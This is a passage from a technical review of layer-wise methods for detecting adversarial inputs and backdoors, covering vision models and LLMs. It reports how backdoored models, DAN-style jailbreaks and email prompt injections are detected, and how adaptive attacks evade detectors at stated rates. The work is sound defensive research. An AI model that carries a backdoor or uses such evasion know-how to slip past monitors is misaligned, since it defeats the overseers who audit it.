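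LARAR multiplies each layer's score by a trainable weight, which Nasir and colleagues intended to concentrate the defence on vulnerable layers. But the easiest way to reduce a loss containing this product is to reduce the weight. Both weights started at 1 and ended near −19, and a negative weight rewards larger changes in activation instead of penalising them. The scores fell anyway, perhaps because another term in the loss penalises changes in the last hidden layer.

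Nasir and colleagues interpret the slightly more negative weight of layer 1 (−19.29, against −19.12) as stronger protection for the more vulnerable layer. A simpler explanation is that both weights roughly reflect the number of training steps. Their optimiser, Adam, moves a parameter by about 0.001 per step at this learning rate if the gradient keeps the same sign. Twenty epochs in batches of 64 make about 20,600 steps, enough to take any weight from 1 to about −19.6, regardless of its layer's score. At that rate, the weights would have turned negative around the end of the first epoch. LARAR's gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the score identified the right layer to protect.

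### Inherited change and amplification

Suppose an attack changes the activations of three successive layers by lengths of 0.5, 1 and 4, and the clean activations have lengths of 10, 10 and 8. The Layer Vulnerability Scores are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50. The third layer scores highest, but its input had already changed by the time it arrived. An auditor who wants to know what the layer did to that input can divide its score by the previous layer's:

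$$A_\ell = \frac{\mathrm{LVS}_\ell}{\mathrm{LVS}_{\ell-1}}.$$

The second layer doubled the relative change, and the third multiplied it by 5. In the third layer, the change itself grew by a factor of 4, and the clean activation became shorter by a factor of 1.25.

In this example the third layer ranks highest on both measures, but the two measures can rank layers differently. If the scores were 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30, the third layer would still have the highest score, but the second would amplify the change more (4 times, against 1.5 for the third). In the intrusion detector, the ratio for layer 2 fell from 1.10 at the start of training to 0.91 at the end, so the layer went from slightly amplifying the change to slightly reducing it.

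For the first layer, the auditor has to compare the score with the relative change in the input. Nasir and colleagues scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1. By a rough calculation, their PGD attack at its full limit shifts a typical feature by about 0.2, which changes the input by about 20% of its length. Layer 1's final score is only 0.12, so the layer they call the more vulnerable of the two probably reduces the attack's relative size.

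A layer's amplification depends on the direction of the incoming change, so it still doesn't identify the layer at fault. Suppose layer 3 multiplies its first input by 5 and leaves its second unchanged, and an attack reaches layer 2 as a change in the second unit. Layer 3 doesn't enlarge the change if layer 2 keeps it in the second position, but enlarges it fivefold if layer 2 moves it to the first. Layer 3's weights are the same in both cases and layer 2 never changes the size of the disturbance, so layer 3's ratio differs only because of where layer 2 sends the change. Attacks such as PGD are likely to align the change with directions that later layers amplify, because they use the gradient of the whole network to find those directions.

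### Earlier diagnostics

In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the vulnerability each layer adds from what it inherits from earlier layers. Their method, InterpretGAN, trains a generator for each layer that turns the layer's activation into a realistic image, keeping the information the classifier needs. The classifier then labels these generated images. A layer's vulnerability is the drop in accuracy from the previous layer's images to its own.

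In one experiment, an MNIST classifier was attacked with 40 steps of PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Accuracy was 52.6% on images generated from the first convolutional layer, so that layer's vulnerability was 47.4 points. The next three convolutional layers added 26.3, 4.7 and 11.7 points, the first fully connected layer added 5.6, and the last two layers added almost nothing. In an adversarially trained copy of the network, no layer's vulnerability was above 4.9 points.

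This measure relates directly to wrong answers, unlike a change in activation, but it depends on the quality of the generators. One layer had a vulnerability of −0.5 points, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the generated images only approximating real ones. The first layer is especially exposed to this problem because its vulnerability is 100% minus its accuracy, so any mistake by its generator raises the layer's measured vulnerability.

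Two of the high-scoring layers included max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 square. The attack changed which position held the largest value in 40.9% of cases at the first pooling step and 18.1% at the second. When Zheng and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling and repeated the adversarial training, MNIST accuracy under a 100-step attack rose from 81.98% to 87.48%. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, two larger networks gained about 1 to 2 points. The diagnosis therefore led to a useful design change, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test comparable changes to low-scoring layers. The change also didn't apply to the first layer, which scored highest but has no pooling.

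*Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework* (Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani, 2022) introduced Layer Sustainability Analysis, which uses essentially the same ratio as the Layer Vulnerability Score but a different threshold. The method pools the ratios from all layers and sampled inputs, calculates their mean and standard deviation, and flags any layer that exceeds the mean by a number of standard deviations that the auditor has to tune. Because this threshold is relative to the network under test, the method flags no layers if all are equally sensitive, however fragile the network is.

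A high score may simply mean that a layer responds strongly to any disturbance, not that it is especially vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Khalooei and colleagues found that in VGG, a standard image classifier, the layers that reacted strongly to adversarial changes also tended to react strongly to random noise, although adversarial changes generally gave higher values.

Their best evidence for the method comes from a toy problem in which a network has to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. Counting from 0, layer 2 had the highest score. Khalooei and colleagues then trained versions of the network that penalised changes in one layer at a time, including the two hidden layers with lower scores. These are the accuracies, in per cent, under an FGSM attack with a limit of 0.3:

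| Adversarial training method | No layer penalty | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.33 | 80.74 | 81.51 | 84.01 |
| PGD | 76.61 | 76.22 | 75.16 | 77.01 |
| FAST | 78.35 | 76.34 | 77.38 | 81.53 |
| TRADE | 74.20 | 76.37 | 76.98 | 81.25 |

Penalising layer 2 gave the best result with all four training methods, so the score predicted the most useful place for a penalty. But the weakness may not have been in layer 2's weights. Layer 2 is the last hidden layer, so its activation also depends on the weights of layers 0 and 1, and training can reduce the penalty by changing any of the three. Block-wise retraining tests the contribution of each group of layers more directly, because it changes the weights of one group at a time.

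The published tables include only one penalised layer for each of the larger networks, so the effect can't be compared across layers. On MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy at a limit of 0.4 from 71.72% to 94.60%. On CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.03, it added only about 1 point in each of two networks. Khalooei and colleagues also first name layer 2 as the most vulnerable in the MNIST network, but later name layer 0 and penalise that one.

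### Disturbing an intermediate layer

An auditor can remove the change a layer inherits from earlier layers by leaving the input alone and disturbing the activations partway through the network. *The Shape of Noise* (2026) introduced the Perturbation Evaluation Framework, which includes such experiments. The framework measures how each layer of a vision model responds to corrupted images, and the patterns of amplification and suppression differ between architectures. The paper uses these profiles to choose where to stabilise a network.

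Layers 1 and 2 can't contribute to a disturbance that starts at the input to layer 3. In the three-layer example, the attack grew from a relative size of 0.10 to 0.50 in layer 3. An auditor could add random noise with a relative size of 0.10 at the same input. If the noise also grew to 0.50, layer 3 would be amplifying disturbances in general. If it grew only to 0.12, most of the attack's amplification would be due to its direction, which the earlier layers helped to determine.

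However, the framework studies corruption, not inputs that an attacker has optimised. Noise and attacks produce similar patterns in VGG, which suggests that the framework's profiles may carry over to adversarial inputs. But a network can suppress most random disturbances and still amplify a disturbance in one particular direction, so an auditor would need to inject adversarial changes as well as noise.

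### Disagreement between layers as an alarm

A deployed detector doesn't have the clean copy that the Layer Vulnerability Score requires. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) instead check whether a single input's activations are consistent with each other. They assume that an attack causes large jumps between successive layers at only a few points in the network, while the average size of the change per unit stays roughly the same elsewhere. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints use a similar check for backdoors.

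Their first test, Recovery Testing, trains a small network $R_k$ to reconstruct the activation of each intermediate layer $k$ from the activation of the last one, $a_L$. It uses only clean data. For a new input $x$, the error at layer $k$ is

$$e_k(x) = \|a_k(x) - R_k(a_L(x))\|_2^2.$$

Suppose an adversarial picture of a cat produces cat-like activations in the early layers but dog-like ones in the last layer. The reconstructed early activations will then be dog-like and won't match the real ones. The detector's score combines the average error with a measure of how concentrated the errors are in a few layers. With four layers, that measure is 0 if the errors are equal and approaches $\log 4$, about 1.39, if one layer accounts for nearly all the error.

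The output layer has no later layer from which to reconstruct it, so Yun and colleagues use a second test there. They apply up to six slight transformations to the image, tuned so that predictions on clean images hardly change even though the intermediate activations do. If the output changes a lot compared with those activations, the image is suspicious. They put the results of both tests on a common scale and combine them into one score.

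On CIFAR-10, the combined score had an AUC of at least 0.99 against FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack (a standard set of attacks) and the optimisation-based Carlini–Wagner attack. Against Square, which doesn't use gradients, the AUC was 0.96. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, it ranged from 0.91 to nearly 1.00 over three attacks. In these tests, the attacker didn't know about the detector. Yun and colleagues also tried an attack that fools the classifier while keeping the detector's signal low. At a 5% false positive rate, robust accuracy was 75.4% when each pixel could change by up to 0.01, and 33.7% when the limit was 8/255, about 0.03. Although 33.7% was the best result among the six detectors they compared, it shows much weaker protection than the AUCs above suggest.

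The same experiments suggest that the layer with the largest error is not necessarily the weak one. In the CIFAR-10 network, some attacks produced sharp error peaks at particular layers, but PGD and Square left the intermediate errors close to those for clean images. Yun and colleagues conclude that these two attacks mainly affected the output layer. The weights were identical each time, so the location of the signal depended on the attack. It also depended on the network. Recovery Testing detected FGSM better than PGD on CIFAR-10 (AUCs of 0.999 and 0.969), but detected PGD better than FGSM on ImageNet (nearly 1.00 and 0.943).

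Even a sharp peak in the error shows only roughly where an inconsistency arose. An error at layer $k$ means that the activations at layer $k$ are inconsistent with those at the end of the network, and the inconsistency could have arisen at any layer in between.

### Probes for harmful prompts

For a language model, an adversarial input is often a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get an answer that the model would normally refuse. A word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, so Liu, He and colleagues look for signs of harmful content instead in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security, 2026). They train a probe for every layer of seven models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe is a small classifier that reads its layer's activation at the last token (word or word fragment) of the prompt.

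Liu and colleagues trained the probe on 1,000 harmful prompts derived from explicit images and 1,000 descriptions of domestic scenes that OpenAI's o1 model wrote to match them in structure. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the probe could barely separate the two sets before the first layer, where the activation represents only the last token. It separated them well from the first layer onwards and almost perfectly in the deeper layers. Its success in the early layers suggests that vocabulary may be enough to separate the two sets, even though the researchers matched the prompts to reduce that risk.

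Rewording harmful prompts made the probes' results depend much more on depth. When a prefix presented the request as fiction, probes in Qwen3-4B's early layers still detected it easily, but those in the last few layers mostly missed it. In other models, text added at the end mainly disrupted the middle layers. No layer was reliable against every rewording, so Liu and colleagues combined several layers that failed in different ways. Across four test sets, their combined detector averaged 93.3% accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 72.1% when the model itself judged the prompts. The detector's AUC was only 0.72 on the test set that includes tweets, which is the furthest from the training data. They also report more than 94% accuracy against prompts written to evade the detector.

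Liu and colleagues also measured how far each rewording moved the activations, using cosine distance averaged over all layers. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 0.09 for added prefixes and 0.47 for added suffixes. They interpret the larger figure as broad disruption of the model's representations. But they read activations at the last token, which a suffix can change, so part of the difference may come from where they measured.

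For rewordings that changed the meaning or framing of a prompt, similarity to the original stayed fairly steady through the middle layers, then fell below 0.6 after layer 25. Liu and colleagues say this drop confirms that the model overrides its refusal late in processing, but their method can't establish that. They say elsewhere that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test the claim, they would need to restore the original activations after layer 25 and see whether the model refuses again.

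### Finding a change and finding a repair

The detectors and probes show that activations can reveal attacked inputs, sometimes very accurately, but the layers where the change is visible may not be the ones to alter when repairing the model. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) compared three ways of choosing the layer responsible when altered inputs make a language model fail: how sensitive each layer is, whether it helps cause the failure, and how well it can compensate for the problem. The three methods selected different layers, and the differences followed a stable pattern across tasks and types of alteration.

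The experiments also tested repairs that added adapters, small sets of trainable weights, to groups of five neighbouring layers. The main test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In every model with a clear enough result to judge, adapters did the most damage in the layers that the diagnostics had flagged, so the diagnostics were a poor guide to where to repair the model. However, these were failures at arithmetic rather than security attacks, and each group of layers had only three training runs.

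## Detecting backdoors from the activations of each layer

A network with a backdoor has learned to recognise its trigger, so its activations on triggered inputs should contain some trace of the trigger. Most methods for finding it compare activations on suspicious inputs with activations on clean ones. These methods can be very accurate, but they need a triggered input, which an auditor with only the model file doesn't have.

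### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) considers a user who trains a network on data from an outside source. Among the many pictures of real cats, an attacker has added a few pictures of cars, each marked with one brown pixel and labelled "cat". The pixel is the best evidence that a marked car should be labelled "cat", so training should make the network represent the pixel strongly, which separates the marked cars from the real cats in the activations of the later layers.

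The method trains the network on all the data, then collects one layer's activations for every image with a given label. It subtracts their mean $\bar a$ and finds the direction $v$ along which the centred activations vary most, which is their top singular vector. Each image gets the score

$$s_i = \big((a(x_i) - \bar a)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The user deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch.

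Suppose the layer has only two units. Four real cats have activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a marked car has (5, 5). The mean of all five is (1, 1). After subtraction, the points are (0, −1), (−2, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, −2) and (4, 4), which vary most along the diagonal. The cats' scores are 0.5, 4.5, 0.5 and 4.5, and the car's is 32.

The method fails if the clean images vary too much. If the first two cats were at (10, 0) and (−10, 0) and the car at (0, 5), the main direction would be horizontal, and those two cats would score 100 each while the car scored 0. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate poisoned images from clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. With 5% poisoned, the proof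 requires the means to be about $11\sigma$ apart, although the method may work at smaller distances.

On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, the attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The method often removed all of them, but in the least successful of the main tests, 57 of 250 remained. Even then, the retrained network assigned only 2.0% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

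The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images, so the learned features are necessary. Tran and colleagues found that the method worked on many of the later layers, and they reported results for one near the end because using it removed the most poisoned images on average. They could choose the layer this way only because they knew which images were poisoned.

Spectral signatures also don't show whether a backdoor exists. The method deletes a fixed number of images from every class, 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones. If the user assumes 250, it deletes 375 images per class even from clean data. To judge from the top singular value whether a class is poisoned, the user would need to know what value is normal for that class. The marked cars raised the value from 1,017 to 1,884 in the cat class, but the bird class had a value of 1,194 without any poisoning.

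### Choosing the layer to read

Later detectors still used activations from a single late layer, usually the last one before the fully connected layers. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) tested whether this is the best layer for detecting backdoors. It assumes that the defender has a trained model and a small set of clean images, and wants to check each new image as it arrives.

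Jebreel and colleagues average each class's clean activations at each layer to get a centre, then measure the cosine similarity between an image's activation and that centre. A real cat image and a car image containing the backdoor trigger, which the network labels as a cat, should both end up close to the cat centre, but the real cat gets close in an earlier layer. They call the layer where the two images' similarities to the centre differ most the critical layer.

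The defender has no triggered images to measure that gap with, so the method estimates the layer from clean ones. It picks the layer in the second half of the network where clean images' average similarity to their own class centre rises most from one layer to the next. If the averages at layers 5 to 9 are 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.90, the largest rise is at layer 8. The detector then adds up an image's similarities at layers 6, 7 and 8, and raises an alarm if the total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean for clean images.

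Averaged over six kinds of backdoor, the detector caught 98.1% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and falsely flagged 1.3% of clean ones. On a German traffic-sign dataset, it caught all triggered images and falsely flagged 5.9% of clean ones. Detection depended heavily on the choice of layer. With a small square as the trigger, the detector caught only 1.3% of triggered traffic signs when it used the usual late layer. Moving two older detectors to the selected layers raised their detection rates from 0.3% to 96.3% and from 46.1% to 86.2%.

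Jebreel and colleagues also tested how well each layer of the CIFAR-10 network, used separately, detected WaNet, a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the whole image. Layers 1 to 6 detected almost no triggered images. Layers 7, 8 and 9 detected 68.8%, 98.1% and 59.8% of them, and layer 10 detected none.

Jebreel and colleagues explain that the gap is widest just before the trigger takes effect, while the network still represents a marked car as a car. A wide gap at layer 8 therefore doesn't mean that the backdoor is in that layer. The rule for choosing the layer uses only clean images, so it would also select a layer in a network without a backdoor. An ordinary car that the network misclassifies as a cat might also cause a false alarm.

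An attacker who knows about the defence can train the model so that triggered images resemble the target class throughout the network. In one test of this attack, detection stayed at 94.2% and accuracy on clean images was 90.3%. Putting slightly more weight on evasion reduced detection to 24.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 80.0%, which might lead a user to reject the model.

### A trigger direction in vision transformers

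These detectors observe activations without altering the model. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the activations also changes the backdoor. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. An additional summary token collects information from the patches for the final classification. Each block of layers adds its output to these vectors, so they carry information forward through the network.

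The researchers assume that they know the trigger. They take pairs of images, $x$ without the trigger and $x_t$ with it, and average the difference in activations at each layer:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big(a_\ell(x_t) - a_\ell(x)\big).$$

If the direction $r_\ell$ represents the trigger, adding it to a clean image's activations should activate the backdoor, and subtracting it from a triggered image's activations should restore the correct label. The test used one selected layer in each of 33 models whose backdoors originally succeeded at least 90% of the time. Adding $r_\ell$ to all tokens sent 93.7% of clean images to the attacker's class, and subtracting it restored the correct label for 53.8% of triggered images. Changing only the summary token lowered these rates to 67.6% and 21.3%, respectively.

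They also removed the direction from the weights. With $r$ scaled to length 1, each matrix $W$ that writes to the tokens becomes

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r r^{\top} W.$$

If $r$ is (1, 0) and a layer would have added (3, 2) to a token, it now adds (0, 2). Removing the component along $r$ reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one attack that still worked blended a faint pattern into the whole image on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

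Altering the direction alters the model's behaviour, which is much better evidence than a difference in activations. But the edit changes the initial embedding and the output weights of every block together, so it shows that the backdoor depends on a particular direction but not which layers would have to change to remove it.

Intervening at one layer at a time gives some information about where the network recognises the trigger. When the trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a patch in one corner, adding the all-token direction activates the backdoor even in the earliest layers. Karayalçin and colleagues infer that the network has not yet combined information about the trigger from different parts of the image at that point. However, adding this average difference so early may amount to pasting the trigger back into the image, in which case the result reveals little about where the network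 recognises the trigger.

The results are clearer for the summary token, where adding the direction has almost no effect in early layers, then becomes effective over a span of two or three layers. This change occurs earlier for subtle triggers spread across the image than for fixed patterns, probably because the network can detect a spread-out trigger in each patch separately. For SSBA, a subtle attack, it occurred at layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets, which suggests that the kind of trigger influences where the network processes it, at least in this architecture.

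Karayalçin and colleagues then tested whether adversarial examples made with PGD exploit the backdoor. On CIFAR-100, attacks on clean images rarely ended in the backdoor's target class (between 1.9% and 4.1% of the time for WaNet). When they did, the activations in the middle layers shifted partly along the trigger direction for WaNet and BPP, which are both subtle backdoors. For a visible patch, the similarity was lower and appeared only in the final layers, because PGD's small limit on pixel changes lets it imitate a subtle trigger but not a conspicuous one.

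Attacking images that already contained the trigger had a more consistent effect. Between about 20% and 50% of them returned to their original class. In later layers, the changes pointed strongly against the trigger direction, even for many images that ended up in some other class. A large response to adversarial changes in those layers may therefore reflect the backdoor as well as ordinary adversarial sensitivity.

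### Combining all layers of a language model

If the useful layer depends on the attack, a detector can avoid choosing one. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, monitor every layer of a language model as it reads a prompt, before it writes anything. They record the change from each layer to the next at the last token, $\delta_\ell = a_{\ell+1} - a_\ell$, and compare it with the changes on 200 clean prompts:

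$$s_\ell = \left\| \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\|_2.$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ contain the clean mean and standard deviation of each coordinate. A shift of 0.1 in a coordinate that normally varies by 0.01 therefore counts ten times as much as the same shift in one that varies by 0.1. The method puts the layers' scores on a common scale, giving a vector $z$ with one entry per layer, and combines them into a Mahalanobis distance:

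$$D = \sqrt{(z - \bar z)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (z - \bar z)}.$$

$\Sigma$ describes how the layers' scores vary together on clean prompts. A direct estimate would be unreliable with only 200 prompts and up to 48 layers, so the method uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction.

The Mahalanobis distance $D$ measures how unusual a combination of scores is. If two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.9 and both are 2 standard deviations above average, $D$ is about 2.1. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, $D$ is about 8.9, because the two scores usually rise and fall together. Min and colleagues say the combined score picks up anomalies spread over several correlated layers, but it discounts anomalies that follow the layers' usual pattern, as in the first case.

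Min and colleagues tested seven backdoor attacks, each with two goals (making the model refuse requests or give negative responses), on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, for a total of 56 combinations. On average, only 0.9% of attacks still succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B. The averages were 4.2% on Llama-3-8B and 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B, but each excludes one backdoored version on which about 77% of attacks succeeded, because it behaved as if triggered even on clean prompts. With these two versions included, the averages are 9.4% and 6.8%, which are fairer figures for an auditor who can't know in advance which models to leave out.

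The detector also blocked 12.5% to 15.7% of clean prompts on average, more than the intended 10%. Triggered prompts are presumably rare, so nearly all alarms would be false, and refusing every flagged prompt would frustrate many ordinary users.

Combining layers gave some protection against an attacker who trained the backdoor to evade the detector. At a moderate setting on Llama-3, 15.5% of attacks with a simple word trigger evaded the full detector, compared with 97.0% for a version that read only the third-from-last layer. At the strongest setting, another kind of backdoor evaded the full detector 76.5% of the time. The single-layer version slightly outperformed the full detector on Gemma-2 without an adaptive attack, but missed 14.2% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, where the signal often peaked in an earlier layer.

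### How depth varies with the attack and the model

Min and colleagues also measured how well each layer's score alone separated triggered prompts from clean ones. The table gives the average AUC for each third of the network and how many of the 14 backdoors had their best layer in that third.

| Model | Early AUC | Middle AUC | Late AUC | Best layer early / middle / late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.807 | 0.821 | 3 / 7 / 4 |
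| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.605 | 0.794 | 0.892 | 0 / 5 / 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.518 | 0.827 | 0.955 | 0 / 3 / 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.580 | 0.722 | 0.872 | 0 / 4 / 10 |

Detection worked best at late layers on average in all four models, but the best layer for a particular backdoor varied widely. On Llama-3, a backdoor triggered by an instruction at the start of the prompt was easiest to detect at layer 28 when it produced negative responses, and at layer 3 when it produced refusals. The attackers had fine-tuned weights throughout each network, so a sharp peak in detection at one layer would not mean that they had changed only that layer.

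The same detector, applied to clean models, also flagged jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model has to process, such as an email). It caught 92% to 100% of jailbreaks instructing the model to play an unrestricted AI called DAN, and every injection written in natural language to request a different task. It was less consistent on injected code, catching 43% of the examples hidden in programming questions on Llama-3 but all of them on Qwen2.5-14B.

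Min and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the three threats peak at different depths: jailbreaks in early layers, prompt injections in the middle, and backdoors later, at a depth that depends on the architecture. However, injections did not consistently peak in the middle. The study tested written injections in emails and in programming questions on each of the four models, and in four of these eight cases the strongest layers were wholly or partly in the late part of the network. The comparison also mixes measures, because the backdoor results use AUC while the detailed injection results use the average shift in a layer's score.

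Unusual wording may also explain some of the differences more simply. Many of the jailbreaks contain gibberish or stock phrases, which could produce unusual activations in the first few layers whether or not they are harmful. Harmful requests without any jailbreak wording deviated most in the middle layers instead. Min and colleagues also found that clean prompts of one type, such as ordinary instructions, could not calibrate the detector for another, such as emails. The score measures how unusual a prompt is, so a high score does not always indicate an attack.

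### Linear probes in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues tried more directly to find the depth at which backdoors appear. They trained fixed trigger phrases, each paired with a fixed response, into 40 language models. After every block, they trained a linear probe to separate prompts that activated the backdoor from prompts that didn't. The probe's direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations, and a new activation's score is its projection onto that direction. For example, if the averages in a two-unit layer are (1, 4) and (3, 4), the direction is (2, 0), so the second unit doesn't affect the score.

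The average AUC at each backdoor's best layer was 0.935, and the median was 0.993. For almost every backdoor, the AUC levelled off after the fourth layer. The report suggests that most of the learned backdoor behaviour appears around that layer.

The test had two versions, which provided a useful control for the early layers. When the clean prompts ended at random points, probes did well even on the input to the first layer, probably because they could detect the trigger's last word. When the clean prompts ended with that same word, probes on the input did no better than guessing, but those in later layers were as accurate as before.

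The control doesn't fully separate recognising a phrase from acting on it. A probe could succeed at layer 4 because the model has combined the trigger's words by then, which a clean model presumably also does. Training the same probes on clean models would test this. Information tends to persist once a block has added it to the running vectors, so the plateau shows where the signal becomes readable but is weak evidence of how much the later layers contribute to the response.

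The attacker's training method had a large effect on detection. When the planted response came immediately after the trigger during training, the best probes averaged an AUC of 0.998. When it could come anywhere later in the text, they averaged 0.865. Part of this drop may come from the labels, since the researchers counted a backdoor as active only if the response appeared within the next 50 tokens. A probe applied at the end of the prompt might not be able to predict when a delayed response will appear.

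Another TrojAI experiment compared a backdoored question-answering model with a clean one. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many mostly inactive features, on every layer of both models. The trigger was the word "playfully", and "talkative" served as a harmless control. If the autoencoders had isolated the backdoor, "playfully" should have changed the active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one, and "talkative" should not have. In several layers the features did change more in the backdoored model, but the same happened with harmless text. The researchers couldn't conclude that any feature represented the backdoor, though they noted that autoencoders trained with more knowledge of the trigger might do better.

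Even without a backdoor, similar accuracy across layers can be misleading. *False Sense of Security*, a 2025 paper on probes for malicious prompts, compared probes at the first, middle and last layers of language models. All did well on prompts like those in their training data and much worse on other kinds. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. They seem to have detected wording and the form of the instructions rather than harm.

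### Finding a backdoored model when no trigger is known

Detecting a triggered input is a different task from detecting a backdoored model. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints, for example, computes its baseline from clean prompts on the suspect model itself, so a backdoored model should produce about as many alarms as a clean one if nobody sends a trigger. A company could use the method to protect a model in service, but not to decide which of two model files is safe to install.

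The auditor could first try to reconstruct the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe this as arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as models grew, but consider it computationally infeasible for today's largest language models because they have so many possible inputs. Even knowing what the backdoor makes the model write may not be enough to recover the trigger. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 competition in which participants received the malicious outputs and had to find the triggers. The best run reported there found prompts that produced those outputs 98.7% of the time, but the prompts' overlap with the planted triggers was only 0.167 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely above the 0.14 for random sentences.

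A substitute prompt may produce the same output by a different route through the network, so an auditor who measures activations on the substitute could attribute the planted backdoor to layers that have little to do with it.

Karayalçin and colleagues tried to detect backdoors without having the trigger, by looking for their effects in a vision transformer's weights. The last layer has a vector for each class that determines how strongly an activation counts towards that class. They measured how closely each vector aligned with the output weights of the first few blocks. There is normally little reason for early blocks to contribute directly to a particular class's score, so an unusually strong alignment for one class could come from a shortcut created by the backdoor.

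The check takes about a minute per model and needs no images. It easily detected models with the WaNet and BPP backdoors and identified the target class, but its results for SSBA were often borderline. Results also varied with the number of blocks and the alignment threshold. The check failed to detect backdoors triggered by visible patches, including TrojanNN. Karayalçin and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the training could evade it fairly easily.

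## Weight statistics tested on collections of clean and backdoored models

An auditor who doesn't have the trigger can still compare a suspect model's weights with those of reference models. A pattern that is common in backdoored models and rare in clean ones can serve as a backdoor signature, even if nobody can explain it. Finding such a pattern requires a large collection of models, each known to be either clean or backdoored. Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, whose organisers trained models of both kinds for this purpose.

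### How TrojAI tests a detector

The TrojAI competition began in 2020 and ran in rounds, each on one kind of task, such as classifying images, answering questions or spotting malware. In most rounds, the organisers gave teams a set of reference models, labelled as clean or backdoored, from which to build a detector. Teams submitted their detectors to a server, which ran them on separate models that the teams couldn't inspect and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used seven of these rounds, with 120 to 288 reference models each.

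This sequestered testing requires a detector to work on unseen models. In most rounds, though, the hidden models resembled the reference models, so a good score is weak evidence that the detector will work on a model from an unfamiliar source.

For each hidden model, the detector gives a probability $p$ that it has a backdoor. TrojAI scored these probabilities by AUC and by cross-entropy, which is

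$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better. Giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and giving it 0.01 costs 4.6. A detector that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.69, so anything above 0.69 is worse than never committing to an answer.

AUC and cross-entropy can disagree. Suppose a detector gives every backdoored model a probability of 0.02 and every clean model 0.01. Its AUC is a perfect 1.0, but its cross-entropy on equal numbers of each is 1.96, and an auditor who flags models above 0.5 will flag none of them. Reese and colleagues eventually made AUC the main measure to avoid penalising teams for poorly calibrated probabilities. This suits comparisons between research methods, but an auditor with one suspect model still has to choose a threshold.

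### Features computed for each layer

A team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) built the standard version of this approach for TrojAI. Their method computes statistics for each layer, or each channel within a layer, and passes them to a classifier such as a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

Some of the statistics describe how the individual weights are distributed. Besides the mean, median, extremes and standard deviation, the list includes skewness, which measures asymmetry, and kurtosis, which measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme values:

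$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{w_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If half of a layer's weights are 1 and half are −1, the kurtosis is 1. If a layer has 98 weights of 0, one of 1 and one of −1, the kurtosis is 50. A backdoor that relied on a few unusually large weights could therefore raise the kurtosis without noticeably changing the mean.

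Other statistics treat the layer as a matrix. For example, a matrix with singular values 3 and 4 has a spectral norm (the largest singular value) of 4, a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) of 5, and a nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of 7. Its condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, is 1.33. Its stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, is 25/16, or about 1.56. Reese and colleagues print the Frobenius formula under the name "L2 norm", but the denominator of the stable rank has to use the spectral norm, because the Frobenius norm would make every stable rank equal to 1.

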